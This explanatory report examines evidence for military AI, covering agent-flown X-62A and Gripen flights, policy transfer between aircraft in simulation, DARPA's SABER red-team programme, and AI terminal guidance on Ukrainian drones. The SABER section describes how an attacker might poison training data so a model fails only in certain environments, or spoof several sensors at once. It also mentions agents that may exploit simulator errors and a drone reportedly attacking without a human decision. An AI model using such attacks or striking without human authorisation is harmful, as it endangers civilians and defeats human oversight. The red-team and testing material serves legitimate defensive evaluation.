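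In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed how much the Air Force trusted the aircraft and its safety pilots but added little to the technical evidence.

### Have Remy

The Have Remy project set out to test transfer itself. Throughout 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that steer a jet away from an incoming missile. Aerospace America, the magazine of an American aerospace engineers' institute, interviewed two officers and a company manager who took part. They describe this procedure:

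1. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and put them through simplified missile attacks with randomised conditions. This is domain randomisation.
2. The best agents moved from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then to high-fidelity simulators.
3. Students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the remaining agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights.
4. The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. A crew of two took off by hand.
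5. In the air, the crew chose an agent and a scenario and pressed "go". The agent flew until it had dodged the simulated missile, the missile had hit it or it had exceeded a safety limit. Then the crew took over.

About half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025 tested at least five AI agents. *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports more than 100 test points, or individual planned trials. That is about 17 per flight and, if five agents shared them equally, 20 per agent.

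Selecting agents in increasingly detailed simulators helps to remove those that exploit an error in the simple simulator, since they will probably do badly in a more detailed one that lacks the error. Developers can also screen dozens of agents quickly and save the slow simulator for the few that remain. Only a flight could reveal an error common to all three simulators.

First Lieutenant James Wang, an engineer who flew in the front seat, said the hope was that real dynamics would be "some intersection" of the randomised ones. The flights cannot show that randomisation caused the success, because neither account mentions an agent trained without it. Selecting agents in the high-fidelity simulator could have been enough to find ones that worked. To isolate the effect of randomisation, the team would have had to fly agents trained with and without it through the same scenarios.

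### Turning left by banking right

Most agents behaved as the pilots expected, such as by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. But Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that agents sometimes manoeuvred in ways he did not recognise as traditional missile evasion. Wang recalled one such turn, to the left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull the nose up, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats and took the jet through a wide outside turn into a dive.

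The geometry suggests a reason. An aircraft's lift acts at right angles to its wings, and pushing the stick far enough reverses it. Suppose the agent banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes until the lift is minus 1 g, which is a force equal to the jet's weight but towards its belly. The sideways acceleration is then

$$1 \times \sin 60^\circ = 0.87\ g \text{ to the left},$$

and the downward acceleration, including gravity, is

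$$1 \times \cos 60^\circ + 1 = 1.5\ g.$$

A pilot could get the same result by rolling 120 degrees to the left, so that the jet is partly upside down, and pulling 1 g, but this takes twice as much roll as the agent's version. At 200 degrees per second, the agent's roll takes 0.3 seconds and the pilot's takes 0.6, a difference that may matter when a missile is close.

Pilots avoid the faster version because people and aircraft tolerate much less negative g than positive. An agent has no reason to avoid negative g unless its reward penalises it or its limits restrict it. The manoeuvre may therefore have been a sensible tactic or have exploited inaccuracies in the missile model. Neither account establishes which, or reports whether the agent had done the same thing in the simulator.

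### What counted as success

The three participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to find out whether the agents would transfer from simulation to the real aircraft, and all agreed that the agents did. They were not aiming to evade every missile, since some scenarios made evasion impossible. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust" and mentions monitoring algorithms that assess how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in flight.

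This is a reasonable criterion for a study of transfer, but a policy can have a small simulation-to-reality gap without being good. Nobody has published how often the missiles hit in the simulator and in flight, or how closely the flown paths matched the simulated ones, so "robust" is the judgement of people who built and ran the project.

The missile was simulated in the flights as well as in training, so its speed, turns and sensor could be made to match. The jet's response, the air around it and the delays in its computers could still differ. The flights are therefore evidence that aircraft control transfers from simulation to a real jet under violent manoeuvres. They do not show that the agents would evade a real missile, or that a real warning system would give them its position in time.

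Lockheed Martin also claims that its engineers could recreate in-flight behaviour in the simulator, correct the agent and update the aircraft within hours. Reproducing unusual manoeuvres as well as routine ones would be strong evidence of the simulator's accuracy. But the company gives no examples of how closely the recreated flights matched the recordings.

### Perfect information and live sensors

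Brigadier General James Valpiani managed DARPA's current air combat programme until July 2026. That month, he told Aerospace America that the agents DARPA had tested on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. Even in the 2023 dogfights, the agent did not have to find the F-16 or work out where it was going.

Suppose a sensor measures the direction of an aircraft 20 kilometres away with a typical error of 0.1 degrees, or 35 metres to either side. If the agent estimates the target's sideways speed from two measurements a second apart, the errors combine to almost 50 metres a second, about a fifth of a fast jet's speed. Taking the measurements ten seconds apart cuts the error to 5 metres a second, but a fighter turning 10 degrees a second could turn 100 degrees in that time. An agent trained and tested with perfect information never has to choose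 between a noisy estimate and a late one, so it may be unprepared for that choice.

In April 2026, the Air Force moved beyond tests with perfect information in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an agent used the live infrared data to direct the jet to intercept an airborne target. The Air Force did not announce the flights until 4 August, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

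Live infrared data are difficult to use because an infrared sensor by itself measures direction but not distance. The system must infer distance from changes in direction or get it from another source. Sunlight and cloud also added noise, according to *AI 파일럿, 스스로 전투기 몰아 적기 잡았다*, a report in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The same report says all earlier X-62A flights used simulated data, which fits the December 2022 and Have Remy flights but leaves out the 2023 flights with real F-16s.

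The agent completed 27 intercepts on eight flights against a T-38, a training jet, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. An intercept here meant manoeuvring into a suitable position, not hitting anything. Even if the agent succeeded on every attempt, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, and neither this report nor Kohler's gives the number of attempts or says whether the T-38 tried to escape. The reports also leave unclear how much of the work the agent did. If the pod's own software picked out the target and passed on its direction, the agent had to handle a noisy position but did not have to interpret an image.

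A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the operators. The Air Force plans to add a radar next, which measures distance as well as direction, so testers could compare the same agent with and without distance data.

### VENOM and the AIR programme

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. Under the VENOM programme, DARPA and the Air Force have converted several ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can use a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back.

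*VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), a release from the US military's news service, DVIDS, reports that check flights began in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one of the jets in July. A test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. The flight shows that the kit works on a fleet aircraft. No report of the flight mentions an opponent, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about combat.

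It matters because DARPA plans to use the jets in its AI Reinforcements (AIR) programme, where agents will have to use the same sensors, communications and weapon models as the rest of the F-16 fleet. Valpiani told Aerospace America that all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had replaced part of a pilot's real experience with some kind of simulation. That was no longer quite true of sensors, because HAVE HEAT had used live infrared data three months earlier, though the Air Force had not yet announced it. AIR will still use simulated missiles.

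The AIR agents are to follow roughly the same course as a new fighter pilot. They start with dogfights, move on to one-against-one fights at increasing distances, and then fight two against two and four against four. A human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at the last stage. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare, such as jamming. DARPA's budget documents show more than $132 million for AIR.

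This plan would test much of what the X-62A flights left out, including deception and missing information. It would also test cooperation, since each agent has to share targets with its wingmen and avoid hitting them. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems and combat beyond visual range as the next step. No results from the later stages of AIR appear to be public. DARPA's July release quotes Valpiani as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

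### Long-range fights with the Gripen E

In 2025, Saab tested an AI agent for combat beyond visual range on three flights of its Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. The agent, Centaur, came from the German company Helsing. Sprenger reports in Defense News that Centaur took over the manoeuvring and recommended missile shots at another Gripen. It had learned by fighting copies of itself in a Gripen simulator. The companies say this training was equivalent to 50 years of a human pilot's experience, and Saab called the combination of aircraft and agent market-ready.

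A long-range fight relies less on exact control than a dogfight does. The agent has to decide when to approach, when to fire and when to turn away, and a small delay in the controls rarely changes those decisions. An error in the simulated radar or missile could change all of them. If the simulator overestimates a missile's range by a fifth, an agent that learned to fire at a maximum range of 50 kilometres will fire too early, because the real missile reaches only about 42 kilometres. Since Centaur only recommended shots, the flights could not expose such an error.

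The opponent was a real aircraft, but of the same type that Centaur had trained against. Self-play can also leave weaknesses that only an unfamiliar style of play reveals, and three flights offer little chance to find them. Sprenger's account comes from a call the companies held with reporters and includes no figures on the agent's performance.

Таралеж's *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция* suggests that Centaur tracked the other Gripen with the jet's own sensors. The Air Force presented the same capability as a new step for the X-62A, but Centaur would have shown it almost a year before HAVE HEAT. Таралеж is a minor Bulgarian site, so the claim needs better confirmation.

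In November 2026, Saab announced that its own AI agents had flown the Gripen E. Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that the agents controlled the aircraft autonomously in scenarios beyond visual range. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that Saab trained them for a variety of air combat tasks. Таралеж points out that the company has not published the number, dates or results of the flights, so the announcement establishes little beyond the company's claim that they took place.

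Reports differ on how soon the agents could enter service. Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* says that Saab expects operational testing or use within months. The Bulgarian report gives a range of several months to several years, depending on the Swedish armed forces and their procurement agency. In Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, concedes that the harder question is how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability.

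Nilsson also claims that an hour of simulated flying on a new Swedish supercomputer can produce data equivalent to a billion hours of human flying. BVR Sim, an open simulator for long-range combat, runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time in a single process on a desktop computer. At that speed, simulating a billion hours of flying in one hour would take almost 10 million copies running at once. Saab may use a much simpler simulation or count the hours differently. Either way, the number of hours does not measure how well the agents cope with a real radar or an unfamiliar opponent.

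### Moving a policy to another aircraft

DARPA wants to eventually move the AIR agents from the F-16 to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. An agent trained to fight in an F-16 would have to adapt to a jet that turns and accelerates differently. The Air Force wants 500 of the uncrewed jets by 2032. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one of them, the YFQ-44A, and its onboard software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. ExecutiveGov does not say whether the software used machine learning.

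Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, tested this kind of transfer in simulation. Every 0.4 seconds, their policy chooses a change of heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. A conventional flight controller turns these commands into movements of the throttle and control surfaces. They trained the policy on the F-16 alone, froze it and let it fly five types of aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent. Each entry in the table is based on 960 fights. The last column shows a scripted set of tactics called Rule A.

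| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller (%) | Wins with the F-16's controller (%) | Wins for Rule A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 8.8 |
| Mean of the four new aircraft | 45.5 | 13.2 | 17.1 |

With the wrong controller, the learned policy did worse on average than Rule A. It won none of its fights in the F-22, the aircraft in which it otherwise won most. This can happen when a jet responds too strongly to the controller's corrections. For example, suppose the F-16's controller moves the controls just enough to correct a 10-degree heading error in an F-16. A jet that responds two and a half times as strongly turns 25 degrees and ends up 15 degrees off on the other side. The next correction leaves it 22.5 degrees off, and the swings keep growing, so the jet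 can't hold its course even if the policy's tactics are good.

Only the tactics transferred from simulation. An engineer who knew each aircraft had to supply a suitable controller to fly it, much as Boston Dynamics supplied the controller that let Spot walk. The Air Force can accept this condition because it owns the aircraft.

Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate across them from 47 to 55 per cent. The resulting policy still needed the right controller, and won only 0.3 per cent of its F-22 fights when using the F-16's controller. The high scores in the F-22 are also partly due to the aircraft, since Rule A did best in that aircraft too.

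With 960 fights, the margin of error for each figure is at most about 3 percentage points. It does not cover differences between training runs, and a second policy trained the same way might transfer better or worse. Sun and Tan recovered only the overall win rates from an older experiment, so nobody can check individual fights. Their radar and missile models are simplified, and electronic warfare, weather and communications are incomplete or missing.

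The X-62A could help test the result in flight, because its software can make it handle like other types of aircraft. Testers could freeze one policy and fly the same scenarios while the jet imitates several aircraft. They could first use a controller suited to each aircraft and then, at a safe height, one that fits less well.

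## Evidence from military red teams and combat use

In most of the tests so far, developers or their customers chose the opponent and the conditions. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can provide a more independent check. Combat against a real enemy can too, although it is poorly documented.

### Why DARPA started SABER

DARPA's earlier GARD programme did not establish how much adversarial attacks harm a military system in the field. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The SABER programme is building a red team to assess ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

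DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that laboratory results leave the question open because researchers usually assume an attacker knows the whole model and controls its input exactly. Their results therefore give an upper bound on an attack's effect, and a real attack may achieve much less. RAND reached a similar conclusion in its study, but SABER is designed to measure the difference between laboratory and real attacks. The call adds that the Pentagon has well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity in operational conditions but no equivalent for AI security.

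An enemy can also attack more than the camera image. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), identifies eight weak points between the collection of training data and the model's use in the field. An attacker could break into the training database, alter the model itself, corrupt the data coming from a sensor or place a patch in front of the sensor.

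In one of the call's examples, which is especially hard to test for, an attacker with access to the training data could make a model fail in one kind of environment while it still performs well on test ranges. If altered pictures taught the small drone's detector to ignore vehicles near water, even repeated flights over a desert range would not reveal the flaw.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

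SABER has two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle crosses rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a rotary-wing drone carries out reconnaissance or strike missions without a human pilot, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four test events. The first event uses only existing attack tools, to provide a baseline.

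The red team has to attack through the AI. It may hack the vehicle to change the model's parameters or the sensor data, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule separates weaknesses in the AI from ordinary computer security weaknesses.

SABER's red team will probably have to fool more than one sensor. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether fooling one would be enough, and the agency replied that the team would need to consider several. The ground vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On the Plymouth boat, combining sensors stopped attacks on a single sensor but not false evidence that agreed across sensors. SABER's red team would have to produce such evidence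 outdoors, for a moving vehicle.

The organisers will also vary how much the red team knows:

- With white-box access, attackers know the model completely, including its parameters.
- With grey-box access, they know part of it, such as its design.
- With black-box access, they can try inputs and see the outputs.
- With hidden-box access, they usually cannot even do that.

Under the call, the organisers will not hand over passwords or model parameters before an attack, so the red team may have to steal them first. Comparing attacks made with different levels of knowledge could show how much protection secrecy gives. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle by 50 per cent with full knowledge of the model and by 10 per cent with none. Keeping the model secret would then prevent most of the slowdown, but only until the enemy captures a vehicle.

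In its question, the bidder named RACER, DARPA's off-road vehicle programme, as the source of the ground vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that four RACER vehicles drove and detected simulated threats autonomously at Fort Knox in October 2026, though a person had to approve any shot. Testers considered the vehicles ready for deployment. The report mentions no attempt to deceive their sensors, so the demonstration doesn't answer SABER's question.

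### How SABER scores an attack

Bastian's slides define the effectiveness of the red team as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

Here $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, rescaled to be comparable. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1. DARPA wants the last event of each exercise to reach an $R$ 40 per cent above the baseline.

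If the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour and an attack slows it to 12, $P$ is 0.6. With $T$ at 0.5, $C$ at 0.4 and equal weights, $R$ is 2. If the team then finds a way to prepare the same attack in half the time at half the cost, $R$ rises by 43 per cent to about 2.86, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but DARPA would have to publish $P$ separately for readers to tell how vulnerable the vehicle is.

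### Contracts and results

DARPA planned to start its SABER programme in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to a copy of the award notice in BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract for work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

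HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids for the solicitation and an end date of January 2028 for the BAE contract. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, then nine months on the ground vehicle, nine on the drone and a final period for writing up. If work began in February 2026, the ground tests began that summer and the drone tests will start around March 2027.

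No results appear to be public as of late 2026. Results may remain unpublished, because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The lack of published results doesn't show whether the attacks worked.

Even a successful SABER programme would not by itself make the vehicles safer, because DARPA has excluded work on defences from it. DARPA will, however, share findings with the vehicles' developers. The Pentagon's operational test office, one of the partners, could make the methods a routine part of testing.

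### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best-documented combat use of AI on drones is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by an American think tank in 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It describes a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100 and works as follows:

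1. The pilot flies the drone to the target area and finds a target, such as a lorry, in the video.
2. The pilot flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the lorry.
3. One algorithm tracks the lorry from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A neural network keeps correcting the outline of the target.
4. The drone continues to the target even if it loses the radio link.

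This is easier than the small drone's task, because a person has already found and identified the vehicle. Ihor Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets applies to that earlier step of finding and identifying them. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that most front-line AI has similarly narrow functions and that people retain control over lethal decisions. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes a possible exception, a drone that apparently attacked without a human decision.

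Terminal guidance helps because Russian jammers often protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres. A pilot who loses the link at the edge cannot steer the drone during that time, but a drone that has locked on from a kilometre away can continue to the target without the link. The software also avoids the radio link's delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds, long enough for a lorry driving at 40 kilometres per hour to move 22 to 33 metres.

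Drones can also lose their links without being jammed. The Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres, communicates by satellite, and steep dives can interrupt the connection. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that this makes target lock quite useful.

The technology has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In September 2026, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. Commanders would be unlikely to continue using the guidance on this scale if it were useless, but these figures don't measure how often the drones hit their targets.

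### What the hit rates are worth

Most published hit rates come from people who fly, make or study the drones, and the figures measure different things. Two further figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) and Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The first article cites unnamed sources, and the second cites a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones.

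| Drones | Success rate (%) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, most missions | 10–15 | Pilots interviewed by CSIS |
| Small drones, highly skilled pilots | 30–50 | Pilots interviewed by CSIS |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20 | CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80 | CSIS |
| Hornet | Above 80 | Russian Telegram channel, in Modern Ghana |
| Ukrainian long-range drones of all kinds | 10–12 or more | Unnamed sources, in RBC-Ukraine |

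CSIS summarises its comparison as a three- to fourfold improvement. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated this figure, so its report is not independent evidence. CSIS's summary gives the range without the number of missions or a definition of success. It also says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, but this is roughly the same claim in another form, because a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a success rate of 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

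The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. A success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is only 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the software may help beginners most. That would still be valuable to an army short of trained pilots, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

A change in what counts as an attempt could also inflate the improvement. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 50 are shot down or lost before they reach the target area. If pilots fly the rest by hand, 15 hit, which is 15 per cent of all launches. With guidance, 38 hit, which is 38 per cent of all launches but 76 per cent of the drones that got close enough to lock on. Comparing 15 per cent with 76 per cent would suggest a fivefold gain, when hits per launch rose only about two and a half times.

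The Russian channel's figure for the Hornet could have a similar flaw, because people on the ground can count drones that arrive more easily than those that crash on the way. The long-range figure includes drones lost to air defences and does not separate AI guidance from other kinds, so it can't be used to contradict the higher numbers. Guidance in the last kilometre also can't help a drone that is shot down earlier in its flight.

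Individual accounts support the claim that guidance makes some strikes possible. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, relaying Reuters, reports that a pilot known as Mex said he hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and would never have reached it without AI. But nobody appears to have published independent hit rates for the same drones, crews and kinds of target with the guidance switched on and off, so there is no reliable figure for how much the AI itself contributes.

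### Where guidance fails

Manufacturers and soldiers disagree most about how well AI targeting handles moving targets. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, a widely used system, can strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. Another company, ZIR, claims a precision of about 90 centimetres and a top target speed of 64 kilometres per hour. But Bohdan, a front-line pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Both accounts may be true, because even a fast car is predictable on a smooth road, while one bouncing through a field changes direction and appearance from one frame to the next.

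Fog, rain, snow and darkness make the cameras less effective, and the software makes more mistakes in dense towns. CSIS reports that current systems will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a weak spot, so a mission can count as a success even if the tank can be repaired.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that drones find their position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that errors can arise during a 200-kilometre flight and that a drone searching for targets on its own could then endanger civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. The Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind most successful attacks on Russian refineries, flew parts of its route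 autonomously when CSIS studied it, but people still controlled most final approaches.

### Retraining and countermeasures

Ukrainian developers typically start with public image-recognition models and fine-tune them on combat footage, which shows real enemy vehicles rather than simulated ones. They prefer small models and small datasets because the software has to run on cheap chips and change often. The military can select relevant footage and let companies train on it inside a protected system.

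The drone footage used for training may still have gaps, most likely in the last seconds of the hardest attacks, where they matter most. When jamming cuts the video link, the pilot's recording stops, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone has stored. A second drone filming from a distance could capture those seconds.

The makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft and drones, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type to retrain the system, and then update all the sensors remotely. No comparable figure for retraining visual guidance appears to be public.

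Each side has adapted to the other's countermeasures. Jamming led to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which Kostiuk and colleagues date to 2024, and machine learning became the main new development a year later. Defenders who can't jam a drone that has locked onto its target can shoot it down or try to fool its camera. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false guns and camouflage. CSIS says that AI software counters such tricks, yet also lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition. This is probably because retraining improves a model only until the other side changes its decoys. Nobody has published detection rates for successive models against successive decoys, so we don't know how long an update stays useful.

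Captured drones could shorten that time. CSIS reports that each side can copy hardware within weeks, and that Ukraine encrypts its software to slow down reverse engineering. The Russian drone in Katola's report had no such protection, and Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software on an Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Depending on what they recovered, the investigators may have close to white-box access.

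### How a ministry can validate a simulator

A defence ministry has to test a new drone before combat, but it can't afford enough live flights to cover every combination of weather, terrain and jamming. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* describes how an American laboratory makes the usual compromise by simulating a robot's responses to terrain, sensor data and threats before it starts live tests. The ministry then has to decide how far to trust the simulated results.

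The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61 divides the decision to use a simulator into three steps. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended. Validation checks how well it matches the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. A simulator that predicts a drone's flight well could be acceptable for testing an autopilot but not for testing target recognition, because its simulated trees don't look like real ones.

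American law prevents a major weapons programme from passing its operational test on simulation alone. The F-35 fighter needed simulation as well as live tests because test ranges could not reproduce dense modern air defences. Testers completed the last 64 simulated missions in September 2023, years later than planned, partly because building and validating the simulator took so long.

In a sound validation for the small drone, testers would choose a set of live conditions, including some near the limits of the intended use, and record the simulator's forecast for each before anyone flies. Otherwise the developers could adjust the simulator until it matches flights they have already seen. After the flights, the ministry would accept simulated results only for conditions similar to those in which the forecasts were accurate.

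Testers learn more if they compare distances as well as hits and misses. Suppose the simulator predicts an average miss of 1 metre, and any miss under 3 metres counts as a hit. In 20 live flights, the drone always hits, but the average miss is 2.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.18 \text{ metres},$$

so the difference of 1.2 metres is far too large to be chance. The simulator is wrong about something, perhaps the delay in the motors, although the drone passed every trial. In stronger wind, the same error could turn hits into misses.

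### Why 20 successful trials prove little

Live trials can reveal an error in a simulator, but a short series cannot show that failures are rare. If a drone fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through 20 trials without failure with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

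A drone that fails one time in seven could therefore plausibly produce a perfect record.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 59 | 5 |
| 299 | 1 |

One failure in 20 trials raises the limit to about 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Twenty flights at the same parked lorry on one sunny afternoon provide almost no evidence of how the drone would perform against a moving tank in fog. The formula also does not account for an enemy who looks for conditions in which the drone fails.

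Simulated trials don't remove this limit. If the drone fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated flights, its failure rate is 1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but that margin applies only to the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model smoke, another million runs won't show how smoke affects the real camera.

### Retesting after each update

A clean test record applies to the version of the software that flew. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and further testing when a system changes after its initial operational test. Frequent retraining makes this testing expensive. A unit that updates its model every week and flies 20 test flights on each version will make more than 1,000 flights in a year, but only 20 on any one version. Testers can combine the results only if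 they have reason to believe that the updates changed little.

Replaying recorded video is a cheaper first check. Testers can run thousands of old clips through the new model and look for targets that the previous version tracked but the new one loses. This catches a model that has learned to recognise a new decoy but can no longer recognise a tank in snow. Replay misses failures that depend on the drone's movement, because the footage does not change in response to the new model's commands. Changes to software timing or flight controls therefore need new flights, as the interceptor with the slow telemetry showed.

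The test clips also need protection from the people and data that shape the training. An enemy who knows that Ukraine retrains on battlefield footage could display altered vehicles in front of the cameras to try to teach the next model a mistake. If testers draw their clips from the same week's footage, they may mark that mistake as correct. They would do better to keep a separate set whose labels people have checked against other sources, and to add footage from new places and seasons before the drones operate in them.
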